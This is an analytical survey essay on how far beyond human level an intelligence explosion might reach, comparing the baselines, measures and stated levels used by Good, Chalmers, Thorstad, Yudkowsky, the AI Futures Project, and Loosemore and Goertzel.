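# How far above human level an intelligence explosion is expected to go

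## What "above human level" is measured against

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones, so that machine intelligence quickly surpasses human intelligence. Writers who take the idea seriously mostly agree that it would carry machines well past the human level, but they disagree about how far, with figures ranging from about ten times the human level to a billion times or more. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the figures measure different things, such as thinking speed or the pace of science, and use different baselines, from the average person to the greatest genius. Some figures also mark the point where an explosion begins to count as one, which may be far from where it ends.

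### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than any human could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

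The argument explains how the process starts and gives a fairly definite starting level, somewhere above the cleverest human. It gives no level at which the process ends, because none of its steps concerns the size of the improvements. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before (5 percent of the first machine's level, then 2.5, and so on). Every machine then designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than 20 percent better than the first. Growth by a factor of a billion fits the premises equally well. Choosing between these outcomes requires knowing how hard each further improvement is, and the argument has no premise about that.

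Good gave figures for the arrival date, cost and value of an ultraintelligent machine, but not for how far its intelligence would exceed the human level. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He based that value on the good chance the machine would give humanity of surviving indefinitely, not on how intelligent it would be, and added that the sign of the value was uncertain. He declined to speculate about the machines that would follow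 the first one: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good's 1962 essay considers the possibility that machines might never get beyond translation, information retrieval, and the kind of music and poetry that gifted humans would find uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Since that ceiling is below human genius, his judgement leaves open how far above genius machines could go. In an endnote, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can when they grow too big. This might explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, including that a larger head would make the human body top-heavy, which would not limit a machine.

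### Why a singularity hypothesis needs a level

A singularity hypothesis is a wider claim about history, usually with an intelligence explosion as its engine. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, went through the competing accounts and found two ideas common to all of them: acceleration, meaning that the growth of some quantity speeds up, and discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts the quantity separately and so arrives at three parts. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity. (There is a rival list of three. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, adds superintelligence to acceleration and discontinuity, with the explanation that the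 earlier chapter had taken it as implied.)

Authors measure very different quantities. Eden and colleagues list several, including Ray Kurzweil's, the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys; Alvin Toffler's, the total output of goods and services; and Eric Chaisson's, energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system per second for each gram of its mass. Kurzweil is an inventor, Toffler a futurist and Chaisson a physicist. Thorstad, like Good, focuses on the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

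Anyone who claims that growth will continue until it causes a discontinuity in history needs to give some account of how much growth that takes. Acceleration alone doesn't set a threshold, because a quantity can grow faster every year and still be too small to matter. Nor does predicting superintelligence commit an author to a discontinuity. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts that superintelligence is coming but denies the discontinuity, on the ground that this step need be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier rises in complexity.

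The growth curve does not show how far above human level an intelligence explosion would go. According to Thorstad, the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of growth rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the version he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. It would then reach a million times and a billion times its starting level within a few days of each other at most. Since the curve passes through every level, it gives no reason to pick one over another, and if real growth leaves the curve at some point, the formula does not show where.

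Thorstad reports that, on the advocates' account, machines might become able to upload every living human into digital form if all goes well, or to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will if all goes badly. Opinions vary on how intelligent the machines would have to be to do this, he says, but most advocates envisage a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

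An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand and six are a factor of a million. Going from three to six is therefore a further thousandfold increase, though it sounds like a doubling. Thorstad calculates how long an increase of three orders of magnitude would take. If intelligence grew at 2 percent a year, it would need almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, it would need twenty, since ten doublings make a factor of 1,024.

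Thorstad cites two sources for the claim about "most advocates". The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude above "the human level", and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Two citations are weak support for a claim about most of a literature. Eden gives the claim some support, since he finds superintelligence in all singularity scenarios and describes it as the work of minds "orders of magnitude more intelligent than us".

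The baseline is a bigger problem than the number of orders of magnitude. In the lines that Thorstad quotes, Loosemore and Goertzel refer to the human level without specifying it, while Chalmers measures from the very top of the human range. Neither source mentions the average human there. Chalmers also gives no number, so anyone converting his comparison to orders of magnitude must first decide how many times more intelligent a genius is than a mouse.

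### Baselines and quantities

Authors compare AI with the average human, the best human, or humanity as a whole. Thorstad's summary uses the average human, while Good's definition uses the best ("any man however clever"). Authors use humanity as a whole when they discuss the pace of progress, because the world's researchers set that pace together. For example, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is twenty times humanity's ordinary pace, which is far more than twenty times the pace of one scientist.

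"Human level" is itself ambiguous. According to the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so the starting point of the scale would already look very superhuman. The term could instead mean a machine that is competitive with a human overall, better at some things and worse at others, but this is hard to define. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, so a test based on price might count a microscope as superhuman.

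The computer scientist Toby Walsh has asked why human level should be the critical threshold after which rapid self-improvement begins. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this objection among the arguments against a singularity. Even if nothing special happens at human level, it can still serve as a unit of measurement, as horsepower does for engines.

Thinking speed is the simplest measure of how far a machine exceeds human level. Good expected computer components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of elements working at once, because the human cortex has some five billion neurons doing so. He was not certain of this, since reliable components might need far fewer operations than a brain uses. On that estimate, a millionfold advantage in signal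 speed would not be enough alone for a single machine to pass the human level. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

A second candidate is the number of copies. Software is easy to duplicate, so one human-level machine could soon become a thousand. It is unclear whether these would be a thousand human-level minds or one much greater mind. Good remarked that if the machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. An author who counts the whole network as one intelligence will report a higher level than an author who counts each machine separately, even if both are describing the same hardware.

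Other authors express the increase as a multiple of the rate of discovery, as Forethought does, or of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The rate of discovery is an output, and it depends on laboratories and experiments as well as on thought. A hundredfold increase in effective compute, which is an input, could make a system vastly or only slightly more able, depending on how ability rises with compute.

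A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. A scientific field has 10,000 researchers, the best of whom does ten times as much work as the average one, and their work simply adds up. A new machine is "100 times human".

| What is 100 times greater | What it means in this field |
|---|---|
| Output, against the average researcher | The work of 100 ordinary researchers, or 1 percent of the field |
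| Output, against the best researcher | The work of 1,000 ordinary researchers, or 10 percent of the field |
| Output, against the whole field | The work of a million ordinary researchers |
| Thinking speed of an average researcher | A year of thinking in under four days, while experiments take as long as ever |
| Number of copies of an average researcher | 100 problems under study at once, with no single one solved sooner unless the copies can divide it up |
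| Rate of discovery in the field | A century of results in a year |
| Effective compute, against a system that equals an average researcher | Unknown until someone measures how ability rises with compute |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 10,000, but the phrase "100 times human" covers both. Many authors who appear to disagree differ by less than that.

### Three readings of a stated level

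Even when the baseline and the quantity are clear, a stated level can mean three things. A qualifying level is the lowest level that an author counts as an intelligence explosion. A scope limit is the level past which an author makes no claims, without saying that growth stops there. A ceiling is the level at which an author expects growth to stop.

Suppose three authors all write "a thousand times human" but mean different things by it. The first means the minimum that counts as an intelligence explosion, so progress that stops at 900 times doesn't qualify, while progress that continues to a million times does. The second means the highest level under discussion and makes no claim about higher levels, so machines reaching 1,001 times would not prove that author right or wrong. The third means a ceiling and predicts that machines will not exceed it, so a machine at 2,000 times would refute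 the prediction.

The readings also need different kinds of support. Someone who proposes a qualifying level should explain why that much growth, and no less, counts as an intelligence explosion or would mark a break in history. Someone who proposes a ceiling should identify an obstacle, whether a physical limit, a shortage of some input, or research that becomes too hard to continue. Someone who sets a scope limit only has to state accurately how far their argument reaches, so the limit is not evidence that growth will end.

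Each author's level must be assigned to one of these readings before it can be compared with another's. Good's "far surpass" defines when a machine is ultraintelligent and can set off the explosion, so it is a qualifying level. His refusal to guess at the principles of later machines limits the scope of his claim without giving a number. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to "vastly superhuman" AI through an explosion, which is also a qualifying level without a figure. The two sources behind Thorstad's survey refer to a minimum target and to "at least" a certain distance. Both are qualifying levels, so they set how much growth the singularity hypothesis requires but leave open how much further the machines might go.

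## Levels set by comparison with mice, geniuses and experts

Some authors describe how far machines will exceed humans by comparing the gap with a familiar one, such as the gap between a mouse and a genius or between an ordinary professional and a top one, instead of giving a number. This way they don't have to define a unit of intelligence, but the level depends on which two minds they pick and how far apart readers think those minds are.

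### Chalmers's argument for AI++

The mouse comparison comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, where it defines the highest of three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

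1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a successful ban.

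He gives two arguments for the first premise, both of which support AI only up to the human level. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

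To get past that level, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because it produces human-level minds but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Making a brain emulation more accurate also stops helping at some point, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works. Chalmers expects AI either to come from an extendible method or to lead to one soon afterwards. That is enough for AI+, which only requires a machine to be slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human.

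The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the third premise, where Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can create a successor that is ahead of it by at least the same margin, and that each successor can do the same until the series reaches AI++.

Each step depends on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer could. The thesis adds a premise about the size of the improvements, which Good's argument lacked.

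Chalmers notes that a long series of equal steps might not add up to AI++. To rule this out, he suggests treating each step as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The thesis therefore only has to hold within one class of machines, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

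Another problem is that rescaling a measure of intelligence, for instance by taking its logarithm, can turn a huge gain into a small one. In response, Chalmers accepts only measures that roughly match ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom. This is reasonable, but these judgements are vague even about people, and are little help in deciding whether one mind is 50 or 500 times as intelligent as another.

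He also has a version for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. It needs one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. The second may increase more slowly. In one of his examples, a hundredfold gain in it requires a thousandfold gain in the self-amplifying ability. On this version, how far the machines would surpass humans depends on the ability. They could be enormously better at programming, much better at science and hardly better at some other things.

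### What could stop the climb

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. With correlation obstacles, one ability would explode but few others would improve with it. Machines might become far better at programming, for example, but not at science or diplomacy. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, include circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money, and motives, as when people ban the research or the machines see no advantage in building their own replacements. He considers motives the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

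The structural obstacles matter most to how far intelligence could rise. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is already near the maximum. He says physics and the theory of computation may well limit intelligence somewhere, but it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive close to that limit. This seems right, but it only argues against a limit just above the best human, and it works about equally well whether the true limit is ten times the human level or a million times.

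A second structural worry is that humans are at a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse even though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that no small change would improve it. Designers can also jump to a very different design that looks promising, which evolution cannot do.

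Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than the other structural obstacles. If each gain is half the one before, the series levels off not far above its starting point. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring all sorts of breakthroughs. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, and an average person was fairly small, but enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important.

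Thorstad objects that this example is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that intelligence brought large gains then, but they deny that it will keep bringing gains at the same rate through a long series of self-improving machines, and one early observation is no evidence that it will.

He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. The example still fails if it is only about design ability, as Chalmers's second version of the argument allows, because Turing's machines arguably had no ability to design anything. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person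 small when the evidence for his ability is how much more he achieved.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a case that supports the opposite conclusion from Turing's. The book collects an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson cites Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. Engelbart's team produced working hypertext and much else that was far ahead of its time. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson attributes this to the fact that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the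 small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thinks the important factor is how quickly and directly an output feeds back into the thing that produced it. He uses this to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. His reply is somewhat convincing, since Engelbart's tools helped people think but did no thinking themselves. Still, Engelbart is as good an example as Turing, and comparing the two shows that a single example proves little.

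Chalmers's main papers on the subject came out more than a decade before Thorstad's objection, but the 2010 paper contains the beginnings of an answer. He says there that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, and that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. Neither point is evidence that the thesis would hold for 49 generations, and the level machines reach depends heavily on how long it holds. With gains of 10 percent a generation, machines would be at about 1.6 times their starting level if progress ended after five generations, nearly seven times after twenty, and a hundred times only after 49. Thorstad's objection removes most of the support for the highest of these outcomes, but it doesn't show which of the lower ones to expect.

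### The mouse comparison in numbers

One way to attach a number to the mouse comparison is to count neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion and a mouse brain about 71 million, by commonly cited estimates, which is a ratio of about 1,200. If AI++ has to be 1,200 times as intelligent as the best human, that is twelve times the "100 times" in Chalmers's own illustration. But if intelligence grows 10 percent per generation, reaching the higher level takes only 75 generations instead of 49.

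The figure of 1,200 is best treated as an illustration of what the comparison might mean, because neuron count is an unreliable guide to intelligence. An African elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in controlling movement. Where the neurons are and how they connect clearly matters a great deal. A genius also has about as many neurons as anyone else, so the count can't be used to distinguish geniuses from other people, or AI from AI+.

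Even with a number, "as far beyond" is ambiguous, because it could refer to a ratio or a difference. A mouse brain has about 71 million neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many. If the phrase refers to a ratio, AI++ would have the equivalent of 1,200 human brains, or about 100 trillion neurons. If it refers to a difference, AI++ would need only about 86 billion more neurons than a human, or twice the human total. The two readings will differ widely on any measure that puts mice close to zero.

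Chalmers describes superintelligence as far greater than human level, so twice human level seems much too low to be what he means. He begins his induction with differences but switches to ratios to ensure that the steps add up. The ratio reading fits his argument better, and most readers probably read the comparison as a ratio.

Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) also supports reading AI++ as a qualifying level. It defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, so an increase that stalled below that level would not count. He discusses the upper limit in the 2010 paper, where he says there is some reason to think that intelligence might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible, but he doesn't estimate how high those limits are.

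### From the village idiot to Einstein

The mouse comparison uses the distance between humans and other animals as its unit. Other authors use the much shorter distances among humans. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky says that people tend to imagine the village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the other. He argues that the two would be almost at the same point on a scale with room for mice, chimpanzees and all possible minds. Part of his reason is that humans are a single species and share the same complex brain design, so the differences between them are minor variations on it.

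The argument is mainly about what progress would look like from outside. An AI could pass the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still dismissed it as stupid, because it couldn't yet do what any human can. It might then pass through the whole human range so quickly that it seemed to jump. Yudkowsky names no level that machines will reach, so none of the three readings applies. But the argument implies that a machine slightly more intelligent than Einstein would have gone only a short way up the scale.

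Whether the human range is short depends on what the scale measures. People are nearly identical in the size or general design of their brains, but not in what they produce, since Einstein's physics was beyond almost all of his contemporaries. This is possible if small differences in the brain lead to large differences in results, as Chalmers claims about Turing. That would support the case for an explosion, because small improvements to a machine could then have large effects too. Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown Turing's advantage to be small also applies here.

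### Superintelligence measured in gaps between professionals

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project call a machine an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if, at every cognitive task, its lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years.

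They explain "twice" for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. They describe the machine's lead over the top researcher both as two doublings more than the top researcher's lead over the median and as twice that lead in log space, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. These descriptions agree only if the top researcher is four times as good as the median. If the top researcher is only twice as good, a lead of one doubling, then twice that lead in log space is two doublings, which makes the machine four times as good as the top researcher. Two doublings more than that lead is three doublings, which makes the machine eight times as good.

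The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a revised forecast, keeps the factor of two and defines the gap more carefully. It measures ability in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. To place a machine, the forecasters ask what share of people it would beat in an unlimited population produced by the same process as the real one, for example people sampled from parallel Earths. They then convert that share into standard deviations above the median. A machine is superintelligent when, in these units, it is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

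The comparison uses parallel Earths because the real one has too few people. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent researcher has to be 6.2 standard deviations above that, or 9.3 above the median. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a hundred billion billion is that far above the median. Finding one would take about a billion times as many people as have ever lived.

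The same level sounds much less extreme when measured by results. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them, and the model's default settings put a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. If every further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies research taste by 3.7 again, the machine, at 9.3 standard deviations, has about 50 times the research taste of the median researcher and 14 times that of the one at the 99.9th percentile. That assumption is very uncertain, because nobody has ever observed a researcher that far above the median, and a pattern that fits the human range might stop holding well before then.

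The December version also replaces "every" cognitive task with "virtually all" and adds a concrete test. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the machine must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. The median professional is defined as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they were all trained for the job in question. This keeps the bar from depending on whether a profession has a few brilliant members or many mediocre ones. The project's most recent update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, focuses on when AI will automate coding, a milestone far below ASI.

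If distances are measured as ratios, the gap between professionals sets a much lower bar than the gap between mouse and human. The table below compares the two definitions, using research taste for the professionals and neuron counts for the mouse and human. Because the figures are rough and measure different quantities, only the broad contrast is meaningful.

| Definition | If distance means a difference | If distance means a ratio |
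|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's AI++ | About 2 times the best human | About 1,200 times the best human |
| AI Futures Project's ASI | About 2.5 times the best human | About 14 times the best human |

AI++ is nearly two orders of magnitude higher than ASI if the gaps in ability are read as ratios. It is slightly lower if they are read as differences, but the AI Futures Project explicitly rejects that measure, which also fits Chalmers's argument badly.

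The comparison with mice gives the higher bar whenever the median human is further above a mouse than the best human is above the median, which is very hard to deny if the distances are measured as ratios. If Yudkowsky is right that the human range is tiny on the scale of possible minds, then twice a distance within that range is also tiny, and the two bars are further apart than the table suggests.

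A low bar in this sense could still be hard to reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI or more computing power for training. Their median was 19 years to go from an AI that matches the best human researcher to a superintelligent researcher, and another 95 years to reach ASI. The 80 percent interval for the second step runs from 2.4 years to a million. They expected AI to get there far faster by doing the research itself. They estimated that by the time ASI arrived, AI would be speeding up progress in AI software by a factor of 2,000, so one week would bring as much progress as 38 years of unaided human work. A lead of 2x in one unit can therefore be 2,000x in another.

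The AI Futures Project treats ASI as a milestone and sets no minimum level that an intelligence explosion must reach. In the December model, the stage labelled "the intelligence explosion" begins once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software. In some simulations the explosion stalls before ASI and needs more computing power to get there. Progress in the model eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence". These limits must generally lie some way above ASI, because they usually have little effect on the time it takes to reach it.

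## Levels stated as multiples, from ten times to a billion times human

Other authors state the level as a multiple of human intelligence. Their multiples run from about ten to a billion and far beyond, and the authors who give the largest ones are mostly counting computer hardware. The most fully argued figure is one of the smaller ones, from Loosemore and Goertzel, the AI researchers whom Thorstad cites for a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude. They argued for it in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an online essay posted under Loosemore's name, and published a version of the essay as a book chapter in 2012.

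### Loosemore and Goertzel's 100H and 1,000H

Loosemore and Goertzel use 1H to mean human-level general intelligence and argue that a machine at 1H would very probably lead to machines at 100H or 1,000H. Their only starting requirement is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, that understands its own design. It must be capable enough to work in an AI laboratory, not just to do housework, and they count the explosion as starting on the day it begins that work.

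It is unclear which humans 1H describes. The first AGI, at 1H, has to compete with the best human minds, but Loosemore and Goertzel also give human babies a power of 1H, which puts everyone at the same level. So 1,000H could mean 1,000 times the power of an ordinary person or of a top researcher.

They stop at 1,000H because they don't think anyone can usefully analyse what lies beyond it. They are not necessarily sceptical about further growth, but they say that pursuing the idea any higher "seems a stretch of humanity's current intellectual framework". They think no analysis could yet reach sensible conclusions about a millionfold or trillionfold explosion, and would leave such predictions until the explosion is well under way. So 1,000H is the limit of their scope, while 100H is closer to the minimum that counts as an explosion, and is the part of the range that supports Thorstad's use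 of their work. They call a rise of this size an explosion because new knowledge would arrive at 100 or 1,000 times today's rate, and such a world would be unlike any in which humans did all the inventing.

Loosemore and Goertzel set no time limit on the climb from 1H to 1,000H. They say that even if it took a century, which requires growth of only about 7 percent a year, it would still be "an explosion of sorts". The first doubling might take five years if the AGI needs rare and expensive hardware, or two months if it runs on ordinary computers. At a constant pace, the ten doublings to 1,000H would take fifty years or twenty months. They think this difference matters a great deal to how well society could adapt, but reflects only a minor difference in the underlying process.

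Loosemore and Goertzel say that an AGI at 1,000H might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year. One such machine would do the work of 1,000 researchers, and the world has roughly nine million. Multiplying the world's research output by 1,000 would therefore take about nine million machines at 1,000H, if their work simply adds up. Loosemore and Goertzel expect people to copy AGIs in large numbers when hardware allows, but they say that if the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of these in a couple of years, and probably not a million. Five hundred machines at 1,000H would do the work of half a million researchers, which adds about 6 percent to the world's total.

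### Speed and depth of thought

Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two ways for a machine to become more intelligent. It can think the same thoughts faster or have better mechanisms for thinking, which they call greater depth of thought. They expect depth to be harder to increase, and perhaps subject to limits that nobody understands, whereas engineers have long been speeding up hardware. They count both as gains in intelligence, since even a human-level mind would be more effective if it ran a thousand times faster. In their summary, they apply the increase of two or three orders of magnitude to the speed of thought and only "perhaps" to its depth.

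Their main illustration of life at 1,000H relies on speed alone. An AGI begins the day with high-school physics and has invented relativity by the end of it. A day at 1,000 times human speed is about 2.7 years of thinking. Albert Einstein left school in 1896, published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity, which also covers gravity, in 1915. At 1,000 times his pace, special relativity would take a little over three days and general relativity about a week. But Einstein needed sleep, and he spent several of those years working full-time in a patent office. A machine that never rested would get 24,000 hours of thought in that day, equal to about twelve years of full-time human work. On that count, the example is about right for special relativity and a little optimistic for general relativity.

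It also assumes that the machine starts out as capable as Einstein. Many capable physicists worked for twelve years around 1900 without discovering relativity, and there is little reason to think they would have discovered it by thinking faster. A mouse that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't do algebra. Loosemore and Goertzel also say that an explosion could create machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches. Speed alone is unlikely to produce a gap of that kind, but they argue mostly for gains in speed.

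Greater speed, unlike greater numbers, helps even when researchers can't divide up a problem. The estimate of 6 percent for five hundred machines is therefore too low for such problems.

### The answers to Sandberg's bottlenecks

Most of the essay is a reply to Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and futurist, who asked on an email list in January 2011 what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware demands, bandwidth, and delays caused by the speed of light. Sandberg was asking about speed, but Loosemore and Goertzel treat his list as reasons why an explosion might not happen.

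They treat economic growth and investment together as possible limits. They argue that a working AGI would attract so much money that the state of the economy would hardly matter, because governments would race each other as they did to the Moon, and industries such as software and finance would pay for practical versions. This is plausible for the early stages, but it doesn't show that investors could also pay for the last stretch to 1,000H, which might cost far more.

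An AGI would need a laboratory to develop faster hardware for itself, and some experiments may be impossible to speed up. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a cleverer experimenter might find a shortcut, such as a tiny experiment that gives the same information as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They also argue that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if those laboratories had also reached the maximum speed of experiments. They conclude that this maximum must be further off, "out of sight", and see no concrete reason why it would stop a rise to 1,000H.

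The coincidence argument shows that experiments could go faster, but gives no reason to expect a thousandfold gain. Suppose a project is 99 percent thinking and 1 percent waiting for experiments. Thinking 1,000 times faster makes the project only about 90 times faster, because waiting now takes up most of the time. Even a 500-fold gain requires waiting to be no more than a thousandth of the original project, unless experiments speed up too. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that their figure of a thousand years of science in one year assumes the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor within that range.

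They argue that an AGI that found its own software too complicated to improve could leave it alone and develop faster hardware. A thousandfold increase in clock speed, the rate at which a processor carries out steps, would be enough for a significant explosion. They also expect an AGI to program better than people do, because it could connect directly to programming tools, but they don't rely on this. However, developing faster chips takes experiments, so this answer depends on the previous one. Clock speeds have also risen little since the mid-2000s, as chip makers have mostly added more processors instead.

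The first AGI's hardware demands affect how many copies of it there can be. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that the explosion will start slowly if the first AGI needs a supercomputer. They expect costs to fall and the growing number of AGIs to help design better hardware, which would make the delay temporary. This argument is about how the explosion begins, and it would apply equally whether the explosion ended at 10H or 1,000H.

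Loosemore and Goertzel are not worried about bandwidth, the rate at which information can move, between AGIs, because research divides into parts that separate machines can work on. They think bandwidth could limit depth of thought inside a single machine if its working memory required every item to connect to every other, since a hundred times as many items would need about ten thousand times as many connections. They argue that clock speed could still rise by "several orders of magnitude" before this limit mattered, because signals in the brain are so slow.

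They give much the same answer on the speed of light. Delays would become serious if a machine's parts were far apart, but seem unlikely to be a problem "in the initial few orders of magnitude". Replacing the brain's signalling with silicon and copper might give a 1,000-fold speed-up, an estimate they call conservative, and that would already be an explosion.

In an early essay, *Artilect*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis compares neural signals, which travel at hundreds of metres per second, with electronic signals, which travel near the speed of light, about a million times faster. A machine with the size and layout of a brain could therefore send signals about a million times faster, but not much more. To go beyond that, it would have to be smaller or rely less on distant connections. A millionfold speedup would be more than enough for a rise to 1,000H, but not for the trillionfold increases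 that Loosemore and Goertzel decline to discuss.

The answers on bandwidth and light are weak because they compare electronics with neurons, and the first AGI would presumably run on electronics from the start. It might need all of that advantage just to think at human speed, as Good's comparison with the cortex suggests. In that case, replacing neurons with silicon would offer no further gain. Loosemore and Goertzel avoid the problem by imagining a human-level machine whose signals are as slow as a brain's. Such a machine would have room to speed up, but the first AGI may not have signals that slow.

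They add one objection that isn't on Sandberg's list, that human-level intelligence may depend on quantum computing. They see no evidence for this and say that, if true, it would only delay the explosion while engineers developed the hardware.

### Bishop's commentary

The 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* comes with a critical commentary by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist. He leaves the technical details to others and examines the paper's assumptions.

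Bishop begins with the requirement that the AGI understand its own design. Humans don't understand theirs, he says, and may still not understand it after building an AGI. If the AGI is a neural network, a system that learns from examples instead of following written rules, the machine and its makers may both be unable to explain its judgements. His point applies to today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks that their developers only partly understand. But those developers have kept improving them, and an AGI could presumably do the same for its successors. Bishop's objection therefore counts against a prerequisite that Loosemore and Goertzel call absolute, but it doesn't make an explosion much less likely.

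He also questions whether a single machine would set off the explosion, since teams of people build complex systems and AGIs would probably work in teams too. This fits the calculation above, in which speeding up world science a thousandfold takes millions of machines.

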